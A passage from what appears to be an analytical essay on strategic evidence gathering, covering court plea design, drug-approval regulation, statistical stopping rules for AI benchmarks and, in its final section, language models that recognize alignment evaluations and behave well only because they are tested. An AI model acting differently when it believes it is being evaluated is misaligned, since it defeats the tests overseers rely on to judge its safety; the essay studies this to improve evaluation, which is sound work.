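So far, we have taken the judge's cutoff as given. In *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2021) asked what rules a society would choose if it could design the whole process. In their model, defendants know whether they are guilty, and the court sees only imperfect evidence. The designer sets a sentence for each combination of plea and evidence to punish the guilty appropriately and spare the innocent. In one version, the designer also aims to deter crime.

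The best rules resemble existing ones. Defendants can admit guilt and receive a sentence that does not depend on the evidence, or they can go to trial. At trial, they receive the maximum sentence if the evidence exceeds a threshold and no punishment otherwise. Siegel and Strulovici derive plea bargains and the choice between two verdicts rather than assuming them. Both are part of the best way to get guilty defendants to identify themselves.

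For example, suppose the evidence passes the threshold for 80% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones, and the maximum sentence is ten years. A guilty defendant who goes to trial would serve eight years on average, so he will accept a plea bargain of eight. An innocent defendant would serve one year on average, so he chooses trial. The court could also punish people on weaker evidence and shorten the maximum sentence to keep the guilty defendant's average at eight years. But weaker evidence separates the guilty from the innocent less well, so innocent defendants would serve more time on average.

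These rules work only if the court commits to them. All the guilty defendants accept the plea bargain, so everyone who goes to trial is innocent, and the court must still convict a tenth of them. A judge who reasoned from the probability of guilt, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, would acquit them all, and guilty defendants would then stop accepting plea bargains. Siegel and Strulovici suggest that the value of commitment may help explain why courts separate the verdict from the sentence and often do not tell jurors what punishment a conviction would bring.

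Their design leaves out the prosecutor's motives, so it cannot be used to predict how long a prosecutor would investigate. It shows that a conviction threshold affects people's behavior before any court applies it, and that the best threshold can differ from crime to crime. A companion paper, *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2019), considers adding a third verdict with an intermediate sentence. With two verdicts, further evidence is useful only if it could move the belief in guilt past the single cutoff. A third verdict adds another cutoff, and the paper shows that this makes gathering evidence more valuable over some ranges of belief.

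### When the timing of the decision matters

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is right 70 times out of 100 with or without the prosecutor's evidence, so a judge who found listening even slightly burdensome would rather rule at once. Brocas and Carrillo prevent this by having the judge wait until the prosecutor stops. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) lets the listener decide at any moment and assumes that evidence takes effort for both sides. Persuasion can then fail because the listener expects to learn too little and decides immediately. If the effort is small, persuasion can also succeed, with results that range from nearly the best for the informer to nearly full disclosure. The result depends on how much evidence the listener expects to get by waiting.

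In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2026) consider an informer, here the prosecutor, who benefits from delay itself. The jury loses something with each day of the trial and can end it at any time. The prosecutor can look for any kind of evidence, but must give the jury enough reason to keep waiting.

One of their prosecutors has a high-profile case, in which publicity makes a conviction more valuable the longer the trial lasts. This prosecutor's best plan is to search for conclusive proof of innocence. If the proof turns up, the trial ends early in an acquittal, when a conviction would have been worth relatively little. If it doesn't, the jury grows more confident of guilt, and the trial ends late in a conviction. The jury is willing to wait because the search might save it from a mistake.

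Their formulas show how many convictions the prosecutor loses through this delay in the example with 30% guilty. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the jury, and time is measured so that a delay of t leaves the jury worse off by t. In the simplest version of the plan, the prosecutor starts with Kamenica and Gentzkow's investigation, which clears 40 of the 100 defendants and leaves the jury 50% sure that each of the others is guilty. After that, proof of innocence has to arrive just often enough to make up for the jury's wait, so the belief in guilt grows as 0.5 × eᵗ. After a delay of 0.18, it has reached 60%. By then, ten more innocent people have gone free, and the trials end in 50 convictions instead of 60. The ten convictions the prosecutor gives up for the publicity would all have been wrongful.

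A second prosecutor benefits from delay because it can lead to a plea bargain. A conviction loses its advantage over a plea as time passes, so this prosecutor wants convictions to come early and searches for conclusive proof of guilt. If the search continues without success, the belief in guilt falls and the case ends in a plea. With the same starting belief and the same delay, about 17 of the 100 cases end in proof of guilt and 83 in a plea. The model describes real plea bargaining only loosely, since it treats a plea, rather than an acquittal, as the outcome when guilt looks unlikely.

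Both prosecutors prefer convictions, but one looks for evidence of innocence and the other for evidence of guilt. So an informer who searches hard for evidence against a decision may still be trying to get that decision.

The verdict is final in all these models, but not in *Slow persuasion*. An earlier version of that paper, *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019), gives the example of a planner who funds climate research while the public decides, moment by moment, whether to act on climate change. The public acts if it is at least two-thirds sure that people are changing the climate. Action is worth 0.5 to the planner when the public is exactly two-thirds sure, and 1 when the public is certain.

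When the belief reaches two-thirds, the planner can stop the research and receive 0.5 from then on. Continuing until the truth is clear gives a two-thirds chance of 1 and a one-third chance of 0, an average of 0.67. But if early findings lower the belief even slightly, the public stops acting and the planner gets nothing in the meantime. The planner therefore continues only if patient enough to accept that risk. Escudé and Sinander prove that, in general, a more patient informer provides more information.

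That result does not apply to a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt. If there are only two possible decisions, evidence is free, and the informer does not care about the truth, patience makes no difference. The planner, by contrast, keeps funding research because action is worth more when the threat is real. Another of their results is that if two parties want the same thing but start with different beliefs, and better information helps them both, a patient enough informer reveals everything.

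### Evidence the court never sees

So far, the judge has seen all the evidence. Suppose instead that the prosecutor can run forensic tests in private and show the judge only an incriminating result. Each test is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others. A single incriminating result multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 63%, enough to convict.

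If the prosecutor may run up to five tests and show only one, an innocent defendant has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one incriminating result, and a guilty one is almost certain to have one. An incriminating result therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 1.5, which should raise the judge's belief in guilt to just 39%. A judge who treated the result as if it came from a single test would convict about 77 defendants out of 100, 47 of them innocent. If the judge knew the prosecutor's method, nobody would be convicted, so a prosecutor with strong evidence may be better off if the court can see every test.

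Brocas and Carrillo point out that a prosecutor gains nothing by withholding evidence if the judge knows how much there is and can verify what is shown, because the judge can assume that anything missing is unfavorable. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, explain that this reasoning can fail when the informer decides after each private result whether to run another test, because the decision-maker generally cannot work out how many tests were run.

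Felgenhauer and Xu also find that demanding more accurate tests can backfire when the informer can fake a result. Suppose an informer gains 1 from approval in either state, starts from a 30% chance that the favorable state is true, and can run one test, which reduces the payoff by 0.1. An honest test with 80% accuracy is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.28. At 95% accuracy, it is worth only 0.22, because a false favorable result is less likely. If faking carries an expected penalty of 0.75, it is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. This informer would test honestly under the 80% standard and fake the result under the 95% standard. A stricter standard for evidence that is easy to fake therefore needs stronger checks or penalties.

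American law limits selective disclosure. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defense any evidence that favors the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. If the prosecutor in the example had run four tests that pointed to innocence before one that pointed to guilt, the defense could show the court all five, and its belief in guilt would fall below 1%.

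A prosecutor who must disclose all evidence keeps the advantage that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because the prosecutor in their model already reports everything and still obtains convictions in 60% of cases. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that exists, so a prosecutor can stop looking once the case is strong enough. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test. Under a code of practice in England and Wales, however, investigators should pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. Defense lawyers can also continue an investigation where the prosecutor stopped.

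### How far a developer resembles a prosecutor

An AI developer chooses which tests to run on its model, sees the results first and usually profits from release. If it needs to convince a regulator, its customers or the public, it has the same reasons as a prosecutor to stop testing once the evidence is just good enough, and to publish only the favorable results.

The main difference from the prosecutor is that a developer bears part of the harm from a bad release, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1 to both the developer and society, and that releasing an unsafe one does 9 in harm to society, of which the developer bears 3. A regulator acting for society would approve release once it was 90% sure the model was safe. At that point, release is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 to the developer. Finding out first whether the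 model is safe, and releasing it only if it is, would be worth 0.9. The developer would therefore keep testing past the regulator's cutoff if the extra testing cost it less than 0.3. If it bore none of the harm, immediate release would be worth 1, and it would stop at the cutoff, as the prosecutor does.

A developer that bears only part of the harm requires less confidence in a model's safety than society would before releasing it. If it had to decide immediately and there were no regulator, this developer would release whenever it was more than 75% confident that the model was safe. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so the share of the harm it bears shrinks as the possible harm grows. Its incentive to keep testing is therefore weakest, relative to the possible harm, for the worst disasters.

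A prosecutor also has to persuade a court, which can still acquit. A developer that makes its own release decision faces no such check. But the developer may be able to withdraw a hosted model, while a prosecutor cannot undo an acquittal.

Finally, a prosecutor cannot change whether the defendant committed the crime, but a developer can repair a model between tests. Someone who sees only the final passing result cannot tell whether the developer fixed the model or just repeated the test until the model passed.

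## Drug approval: who decides that the evidence is enough

A drug company pays for its own trials and can end them when it likes, but someone else decides whether patients get the drug. In the United States, doctors and patients once made that decision themselves. Since 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before they can be sold, and its powers have grown over time. Henry and Ottaviani model three stages of this history as games between a company and a decision-maker. The drug and the trials are the same in each game, but the games differ in whether the decision-maker can demand more evidence and whether it can commit to a standard before testing begins.

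### The model

The company is the informer. It pays c a year for testing and gains v from approval, whether the drug is good or bad. The decision-maker pays nothing for the tests. It gains from approving a good drug, loses from approving a bad one, and gets zero if it refuses. Both parties start with the same belief, see every result as it arrives, and discount later payoffs at an annual rate of r. Approval and refusal are final.

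Evidence arrives continuously. On average it pushes the logarithm of the odds up at a steady rate if the drug is good, and down at the same rate if it is bad, with random noise on top. The company always chooses the abandonment standard, because nobody can force it to go on testing. Its expected payoff is

Ψ × v − (1 − Ψ − ψ) × c/r.

Here Ψ is the chance of reaching the approval standard, with later successes counting for less, and ψ is the same quantity for the abandonment standard. Testing forever would cost c/r, and the bracket gives the share of that sum the company expects to spend. The decision-maker's expected payoff is

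Ψ × [S × gain − (1 − S) × loss],

where S is the approval standard. The examples below use the payoffs from the opening section: the decision-maker gains 1 from a good drug and loses 9 from a bad one, so its cutoff is 90%. Testing starts from even odds.

### Before 1938: the company asks once

In the early twentieth century, a company could start selling a drug whenever it chose. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 punished adulteration and false labeling but did not require anyone's approval. The American Medical Association had set up a council in 1905 that screened drugs using the evidence companies supplied. The council could withhold its endorsement but could not order more research. Henry and Ottaviani call this arrangement informer authority, in which the company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request and the decision-maker must decide on the evidence it has.

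Like the prosecutor who controls when to stop, the company ends its testing at the decision-maker's cutoff. If testing is free and nobody minds delay, every good drug reaches 90% eventually. The odds have to rise from 1:1 to 9:1 on the way, so a good drug must be nine times as likely to get there as a bad one. One bad drug in nine, or 11%, therefore wins approval. In general,

share of bad drugs approved = starting odds ÷ cutoff odds.

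When testing costs money, the company abandons drugs that look unpromising. The higher the approval standard, the sooner it gives up, because meeting the standard takes longer and costs more. Like the judge in the prosecutor's case, the decision-maker gains nothing on average from the tests, however cheap they are.

### After 1938: the regulator can ask for more

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit safety data to the FDA before selling a drug. The agency gradually gained the power to require more evidence if the first submission did not satisfy it. In the model, the company can now resume testing after a refusal, the decision-maker knows this, and neither side can commit to anything in advance.

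At the cutoff, approval is worth zero to the decision-maker, so it loses nothing by waiting and may learn something. It holds out until the loss from delaying a probably good drug equals the value of further evidence. If the company never gave up, the decision-maker's payoff from approving at odds O would be proportional to

O^(−k) × (1 − 9/O), where k = ½ × [√(1 + 4r/m) − 1]

and m is the yearly rise in the logarithm of a good drug's odds. The first factor falls as O grows, because higher odds take longer to reach. The second rises, because fewer bad drugs get through. The best choice is O = 9 × (1 + k)/k. Suppose m is 1, so that a year of testing typically multiplies a good drug's odds by about 2.7, and r is 11%. Then k is 0.1 and the decision-maker holds out for odds of 99 to 1, eleven times the cutoff odds.

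The company gives up on some drugs, and it does so sooner because the approval standard is so high. This slightly reduces what the regulator gains by holding out for more evidence. The outcome is a pair of standards, the regulator's for approval and the company's for giving up, where each is the best response to the other.

### After 1962: a standard fixed in advance

After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 gave the FDA authority over every stage of drug testing. Henry and Ottaviani treat the modern FDA as able to commit to an approval standard before research starts, for example by fixing the permitted margin of error. Their model fits the agency only loosely, since the FDA still uses a good deal of discretion, but it shows the value of such a commitment.

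A regulator that can bind itself to a standard chooses a more lenient one than it would otherwise require. Lowering the standard slightly from that level does the regulator almost no harm, because that level was already its best choice. But the lower standard persuades the company to keep testing drugs it would have dropped, and the regulator gets the extra evidence without paying for it. The best standard is higher for a drug that looks promising at the start, because the company needs less encouragement to test it.

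This works only if the regulator is bound by its promise, because once a drug has reached the promised standard, the regulator would rather wait for more evidence. A company that expected it to wait would give up as early as it would without the promise.

The table applies the equations in Henry and Ottaviani's online appendix to the running example. Testing costs 0.1 a year, and approval is worth 1 to the company. The last row shows what a single owner would do if they paid for the tests, made the decision, and received both parties' payoffs.

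| Arrangement | Approval standard | Abandonment standard | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Company's payoff | Decision-maker's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | 90% | 13% | 87% | 9.7% | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| No commitment | 99.0% | 23% | 70% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Standard fixed in advance | 98.2% | 20% | 75% | 1.3% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Single owner | 97% | 10% | 89% | 3.1% | – | – | 0.37 |

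The regulator's power to ask for more evidence keeps nearly all the bad drugs out, but patients also lose 17 good drugs in every hundred that they would have had under informer authority. Most of these losses go unnoticed because the company stopped testing the drugs. Fixing the standard in advance recovers five of those 17 and leaves both the regulator and the company better off than if the regulator made no commitment. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the benefit to both holds in general.

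### When the company should decide

If testing were free and delay harmless, both of the later arrangements would reach certainty and avoid errors of either kind, so informer authority would be the worst of the three. Henry and Ottaviani show that informer authority instead gives the largest total payoff when the cost of research is above a certain level, when the discount rate is high enough, or when approval is worth enough to the company.

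Two effects produce this result. The company pays for all the research and ignores what the evidence is worth to others, so in every arrangement it gives up sooner than a single owner would. Informer authority discourages the company least because its approval standard is low. The decision-maker ignores the company's costs and profit, so when research is expensive, it can demand more evidence than is worthwhile for the two of them together.

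Informer authority comes last in the table, but it comes first if the cost of testing and the company's gain from approval both triple while the decision-maker's payoffs stay the same. The company's trade-off between cost and gain doesn't change, so all three arrangements keep the same standards and approve the same drugs. But the company's payoffs triple, which changes the totals to 0.80 under informer authority, 0.46 without commitment, and 0.56 with a fixed standard. A single owner would now approve at 89% and give up at 13%, which are almost exactly the standards under informer authority.

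The ranking has changed even though every patient is treated the same as before. Informer authority now ranks first because the total gives the company's profit the same weight as patients' health, and the whole 0.80 goes to the company. Anyone who cares only about patients would rank informer authority last in both cases, since it always leaves the decision-maker with zero. Raising only the cost of testing, with the company's gain held at 1, also puts informer authority ahead of the fixed standard, but only once the cost reaches about 0.4 a year. At that cost, so little testing is worthwhile that the total is about 0.02 under either.

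Counting the company's profit is defensible. In Henry and Ottaviani's application to drugs, that profit comes from the price patients pay, so the payment cancels out and the total is the drug's value to patients minus the cost of research. They find that informer authority does better than a standard fixed on the patients' behalf when the price is above a certain level. A high price already leads patients to demand strong evidence, and a regulator acting only for them would demand even more.

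The result also depends on what the regulator wants. The regulator that does worse in the comparison commits to a standard while ignoring the company's costs and profit. A regulator that weighed everyone's payoffs could commit to 90% if that were best, so it could never do worse than informer authority. Henry and Ottaviani's result is therefore a reason for regulators to take the cost of research into account, but only a weak reason for leaving the decision to companies.

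A regulator that weighs all the costs and benefits will sometimes set a stricter standard if it can commit to one in advance. When a drug's price is high, even a small chance of approval may be worth enough for a company to keep testing a poor drug, and a tough standard stops it from wasting money and trial patients. The FDA can also block testing in people before it starts. Henry and Ottaviani cite a study of 1,410 applications to begin such testing in 2013. The agency put 8.9% of them on hold and later allowed about half of those to go ahead.

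### Lowering the standard after bad news

A decision-maker who keeps the standard fixed misses a chance to gain when the company is about to give up. In the running example, the company drops the drug when the belief falls to 20%, and the decision-maker gets nothing. If the decision-maker instead lowered the standard at that point from 98.2% to 95%, the company would continue until the belief fell to 16%. There is about a 6% chance that the belief would reach 95% first, and approval would then be worth 0.5 to the decision-maker, so lowering the standard brings a small gain.

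*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) works out the best rule of this kind when the regulator may use any approval rule. The standard stays at a fixed level until the evidence is so poor that the company is about to quit. From then on, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company testing. The standard never goes back up, even if the results improve. Once the evidence falls to a fixed lower limit, the regulator lets the company quit. To apply the rule, the regulator needs to know only the current evidence and the lowest point it has reached.

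When the regulator lowers its standard for a drug that has done badly, each approval is still worth having, because the regulator never approves below its own cutoff. Drugs that do well from the start still have to meet the original standard. The standard changes only because the company can abandon the trial. In Wald's problem the person who wants the evidence also pays for it, so the best standard stays fixed. The rule does not need a formal commitment, since McClellan shows that an equilibrium with the same outcome exists when the regulator is free to change its mind.

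The theory predicts more mistaken approvals after longer trials. With a fixed standard of 98.2%, 1.8% of approved drugs are bad, however long their trials took. If the standard falls toward 90% during a long and difficult trial, the share of bad drugs among those late approvals rises toward 10%. An earlier version of the paper, McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2017), reports that longer trials did go with more mistaken approvals in FDA data. This fits the theory but does not confirm it because, as McClellan notes, the same pattern can arise with a single decision-maker if drugs vary in how good they are instead of being simply good or bad. A drug with a small effect takes a long time to judge and is easy to get wrong.

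When testing begins, companies often know more than the regulator about their drugs, for instance from animal experiments. McClellan finds that the regulator may do best to offer two routes. A company that says it is confident can choose a fast track with a low initial standard. If its results fall below a set line, it leaves the fast track and faces a higher standard. A company with private doubts expects to fall below that line more often, so the fast track appeals to it less, and the regulator learns something about a company's confidence from its choice.

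### Making bad drugs unprofitable to test

A company may even test a drug it knows is useless, hoping for a lucky result. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings in $100 million, testing a useless drug loses $5 million on average. If approval brings in $1 billion, testing one makes $40 million on average. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If companies test them all, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

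Testing a useless drug does not pay as long as

chance that it wins approval × profit from approval ≤ cost of testing.

Bates and colleagues applied this condition to three simplified versions of FDA practice, with a total trial cost of $50 million. The last column follows from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | Profit above which testing one pays |
|---|---|---|
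| Two trials, both significant at the 5% level | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, significant at the 1% level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, either one significant at the 5% level | 4.9% | $1 billion |

A few drugs have earned more than $100 billion, so even the strictest version could in principle tempt a company to bluff. The loosest version is less strict than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost reputation, both of which would make bluffing less attractive.

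The condition that useless drugs cannot make a profit ties the standard of evidence to money, which an ordinary 5% test does not do. It is also strongly justified when the regulator has no idea how many of the drugs awaiting testing are useless. If nearly all of them are, any scheme that makes useless drugs profitable to test will do more harm than good. Bates and colleagues prove that the schemes with the best worst case are exactly those that meet this condition.

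### Contracts that hold up under any stopping rule

A company that can watch its results and choose when to stop has more chances to exploit a lucky result, for the same reason that repeated looks at a clinical trial produce more false positives. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) identifies the contracts that remain safe in this situation and describes them using e-processes.

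An e-process is a running score of the evidence in a product's favor. It is never negative, and if the product is bad, its average value is at most 1 whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop. The likelihood ratio from the opening section is an example. A pass doubled it and a failure divided it by three, and a bad product passed 40% of the time. After one more round, a bad product's score is on average

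0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1

times what it was before. A good product, which passes 80% of the time, multiplies its score by 1.67 on average, so after five rounds the average is about 13.

Suppose a company pays an entry fee and, whenever it chooses to stop, receives the fee multiplied by its current score. If its product is bad, no strategy gives it an expected profit, whether it stops after a lucky streak or keeps going after a bad one in the hope of recovering. A company with a good product can expect to profit. Chugg and colleagues prove that a contract that pays once, at the end, rules out an expected profit for bad products under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry fee is an e-process.

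Approval is usually all or nothing, but the same idea gives a standard for it. A bad product's score has at most a 1-in-a chance of ever reaching a, so the regulator is safe if it requires a score of at least

profit from approval ÷ cost of entry.

For a $50 million trial of a drug worth $10 billion, the required score is 200. If the required score were 20, which corresponds to a 5% error rate, a useless drug could earn its maker up to $500 million on average.

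A regulator can also give its reward in installments, such as permission to sell first to a few patients and later to more. The company keeps each installment even if later results are bad, so the reward no longer falls when the score does. Chugg and colleagues treat the entry fee as a budget for these installments. An installment granted when the score first reaches *a* uses up 1/*a* of its value, and the total used must not exceed the fee. With a fee of $50 million, the regulator could allow sales worth $40 million at a score of 4, which uses up $10 million, and another $800 million at a score of 20, which uses up the remaining $40 million.

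These guarantees hold only if the score is right. If a bad product actually passes 70% of the time, its score grows by half each round on average, and the contract rewards the company for testing it. The score must also include every result, even those the company would rather leave out. The regulator needs to know roughly how much approval is worth to the company, although the FDA does not control drug prices or profits. A contract with zero expected profit deters a cautious company but may still attract one that is risking other people's money.

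### Paying for tests instead of lowering the standard

McClellan's regulator keeps a company testing by accepting weaker evidence. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) keeps the standard of evidence fixed and has the regulator refund part of the research costs if it approves the product. The standard is an e-process score of 20, which limits the chance of approving an ineffective product to at most 5%, however many trials the company runs. Neither the regulator nor the company knows at the start how well the product works.

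One simulation tested an antibiotic that cures 65% of patients, where approval required a cure rate of 50%. Antibiotics earn little, so companies tend to abandon them. Approval was worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society, and each trial cost $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. The best refund was 10.8% of the trial costs. It reduced the chance that the company would drop out by about 22% and raised the benefit to society by about 5.5%.

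Testing in stages mattered much more. A company that could run up to four trials of 200 patients, deciding after each whether to continue, produced over 35% more social benefit than one limited to a single trial of up to 800 patients, even with the best refund in both cases. Both figures are for an antibiotic that works, and the measure of social benefit leaves out the harm of approving one that doesn't, so the study cannot show whether a score of 20 is the right standard. But it suggests that a regulator worried about losing good products should try cheaper and more flexible testing before accepting weaker evidence.

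### Where AI developers fit

An AI developer that needs nobody's permission to release a model is in much the same position as a drug company before 1938. Its customers decide whether to use the model, largely on evidence the developer provides. But leaving the decision to customers is harder to justify for AI, because a bad drug harms the patient who takes it, while a cyberattack carried out with an AI model mostly hurts people who never chose to use the model.

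Suppose customers gain 1 from a safe model, while an unsafe one causes 9 in harm, of which they bear only 1. They will use a model if they think it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. If they start from even odds, a developer that cares only about sales has no reason to test. If customers bore all 9, the developer would first have to convince them that the model was at least 90% likely to be safe.

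A government that can delay a release until it is satisfied with the evidence has roughly the power the FDA gained after 1938. The theoretical model implies that developers would then test promising AI models for longer and drop doubtful ones sooner. If the government also published its standard in advance and kept to it, developers would have more reason to keep testing the doubtful ones.

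## Testing a language model: when to stop and what the results show

Much of the evidence about a language model comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers ask it more than once. With 200 tasks, 1,000 questions per task and five repetitions, they need a million answers. Some longer tasks cost hundreds of dollars each. Testers usually choose the number of repetitions in advance and run them all, even if the score settles early.

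*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool that can end an evaluation sooner. Pilditch works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release.

### Stopping when the score is precise

The tool calculates a credible interval for the model's score. This is the range that contains the true score with a chosen probability, 97% by default, given the answers so far and some starting assumptions. Testing stops when

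upper end of the interval − lower end < δ,

where δ is a width the tester has chosen. A δ of 0.05 pins the score down to about 2.5 percentage points either way.

optstop recalculates the intervals after each batch of answers and applies the rule at two levels. For a single question, it stops the repetitions once the interval for that question is narrow enough. For a group of questions, usually one task given to one model, it estimates all the questions together, so that those with few answers borrow information from the rest. It ends the whole group once the interval for the group's score is narrow enough. If an interval stops shrinking before it reaches the chosen width, a fallback rule ends the testing anyway, because more answers would add little.

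Some scores take longer to pin down than others. For n independent pass-or-fail trials with a true pass rate of p, the width of a 97% interval is roughly

2 × 2.17 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a confidence interval of the same width, estimating a pass rate near 50% takes about five times as many trials as estimating one near 5%. Halving the width takes four times as many trials at any pass rate.

A low score can look precise after too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, which would produce a narrow interval close to zero. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. If δ is 0.05, the interval must therefore be narrower than 0.01 to meet the threshold.

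Pilditch tried the tool on nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each. Three used pass-or-fail questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 5% on hard competition mathematics, and its GPT-4o scored about 50% on graduate-level science and 83% on a broad test of knowledge. In the other six, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed writing tasks, and Pilditch set strict length limits in some runs to lower the quality. Every evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the score at that point with the final score from the same run.

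optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail questions and 95% for writing scored on a continuous scale, because a detailed score carries more information than a pass or a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

These errors are differences between the early score and the full run's score, which may itself be inaccurate. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Stopping early also makes it easier to miss rare dangerous behavior, and an average score does not reveal this. One of the writing evaluations would have stopped after 54 trials, so it would have used at most 54 of its 200 tasks. If only one of the 200 had exposed dangerous behavior, the chance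 of reaching it would have been at most 27%.

The method requires the observations in a group to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. This fails if the model changes partway through, or if the tester picks later questions based on earlier answers. The questions must also come in random order, because a run that began with the easy ones could stop with too high a score. AISI's testing software can shuffle the questions but does not by default. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses an e-process to limit false releases from a system that keeps revising a single answer until it looks good enough, a case where exchangeability fails by design.

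### Six reasons to stop

Precision is only one reason to end an evaluation. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes six rules for stopping and uses Pocock's constant limit from clinical trials to allow for repeated looks at the results.

| Rule | Testing stops when | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | the difference between two models is statistically significant | Which model scores higher? |
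| Equivalence margin | the difference is within a range too small to matter | Are the two models interchangeable? |
| Precision | the interval around one model's score is narrow enough | What is the score? |
| Threshold crossing | the score is confidently above or below a set mark | Does the model pass? |
| Futility | a difference large enough to matter has become unlikely | Is the comparison worth finishing? |
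| Diminishing returns | more examples would hardly narrow the interval | Is more data worth its cost? |

They tested the approach on results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points used 80% less data than the full benchmark. The diminishing-returns rule used 44% less, and its intervals were only 0.13 points wider than those from the full benchmark. Combining rules saved more data than using one alone. For example, estimating every score to within 2 points took half the data, but only 30% if testers also dropped a model as soon as it was clearly below 60 points.

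When the aim was to compare models, a small fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of 1,000 pairs of models, while the sequential method separated 76%. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for making so many comparisons, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

Threshold crossing is the stopping rule closest to Wald's test and to a release decision. If the pass mark is 90%, the tester can fail a model that scores around 40% long before its score is precise. But the tester still cannot say whether a model passes if its interval runs from 88% to 92%, even though that score is precise. A clear pass helps only if scores above the mark are associated with safety.

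### A precise score can say little about safety

Consider a test of how often models refuse dangerous requests. Safe models refuse 92% of them on average and unsafe models 90%, but models of each kind vary, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A new model scores 94%. If the variation and the measurement error both follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio of that score is

exp{[(x − u)² − (x − s)²] ÷ [2 × (d² + e²)]},

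where x is the measured score, s and u are the averages for safe and unsafe models, d is the variation among models of the same kind, and e is the measurement error. More trials reduce only e. The table starts from even odds that the model is safe.

| Test | Safe average | Unsafe average | Measurement error | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a score of 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test, rough score | 92% | 90% | 2 points | 1.35 | 57% |
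| Refusal test, exact score | 92% | 90% | 0 | 1.45 | 59% |
| A more telling test, rough score | 92% | 84% | 2 points | 11 | 92% |

An exact score on the refusal test would take endless trials and would raise the belief that the model is safe by only two percentage points. A rough score on the more informative test raises it past the 90% cutoff from the opening section. Yet with a δ of 0.05, optstop would keep running the more informative test, because a measurement error of 2 points gives an interval almost 9 points wide. It would stop the refusal test once the score was precise, even though the tester had learned little about safety.

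Pilditch designed optstop to measure performance, so this is not a flaw. Choosing between two hypotheses, as Wald's test does, is a separate task that requires knowing how safe and unsafe models would score. Nobody has a large collection of models known to be safe or unsafe from which to learn this. A benchmark score is therefore only a surrogate endpoint, like the extra heartbeats in the cardiac trial.

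### Models that recognize a test

A test is less informative if an unsafe model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A model may consider this possibility, dismiss it, and behave as it would have anyway, so the figure does not show how often the results were misleading.

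During its own audits, Anthropic read the model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of being tested affected behavior. This awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to results cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

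The next table shows how much this could matter. As in the opening section, a safe model passes a round 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40%. An unsafe model that recognizes the test is assumed to pass as often as a safe one. The table uses the figures of 43% and 96% as worst cases, since it counts every instance of awareness as hiding a problem.

| Share of rounds in which an unsafe model recognizes the test | Its pass rate | Effect of one pass on the odds of safety | Straight passes needed to get from even odds to 90% |
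|---|---|---|---|
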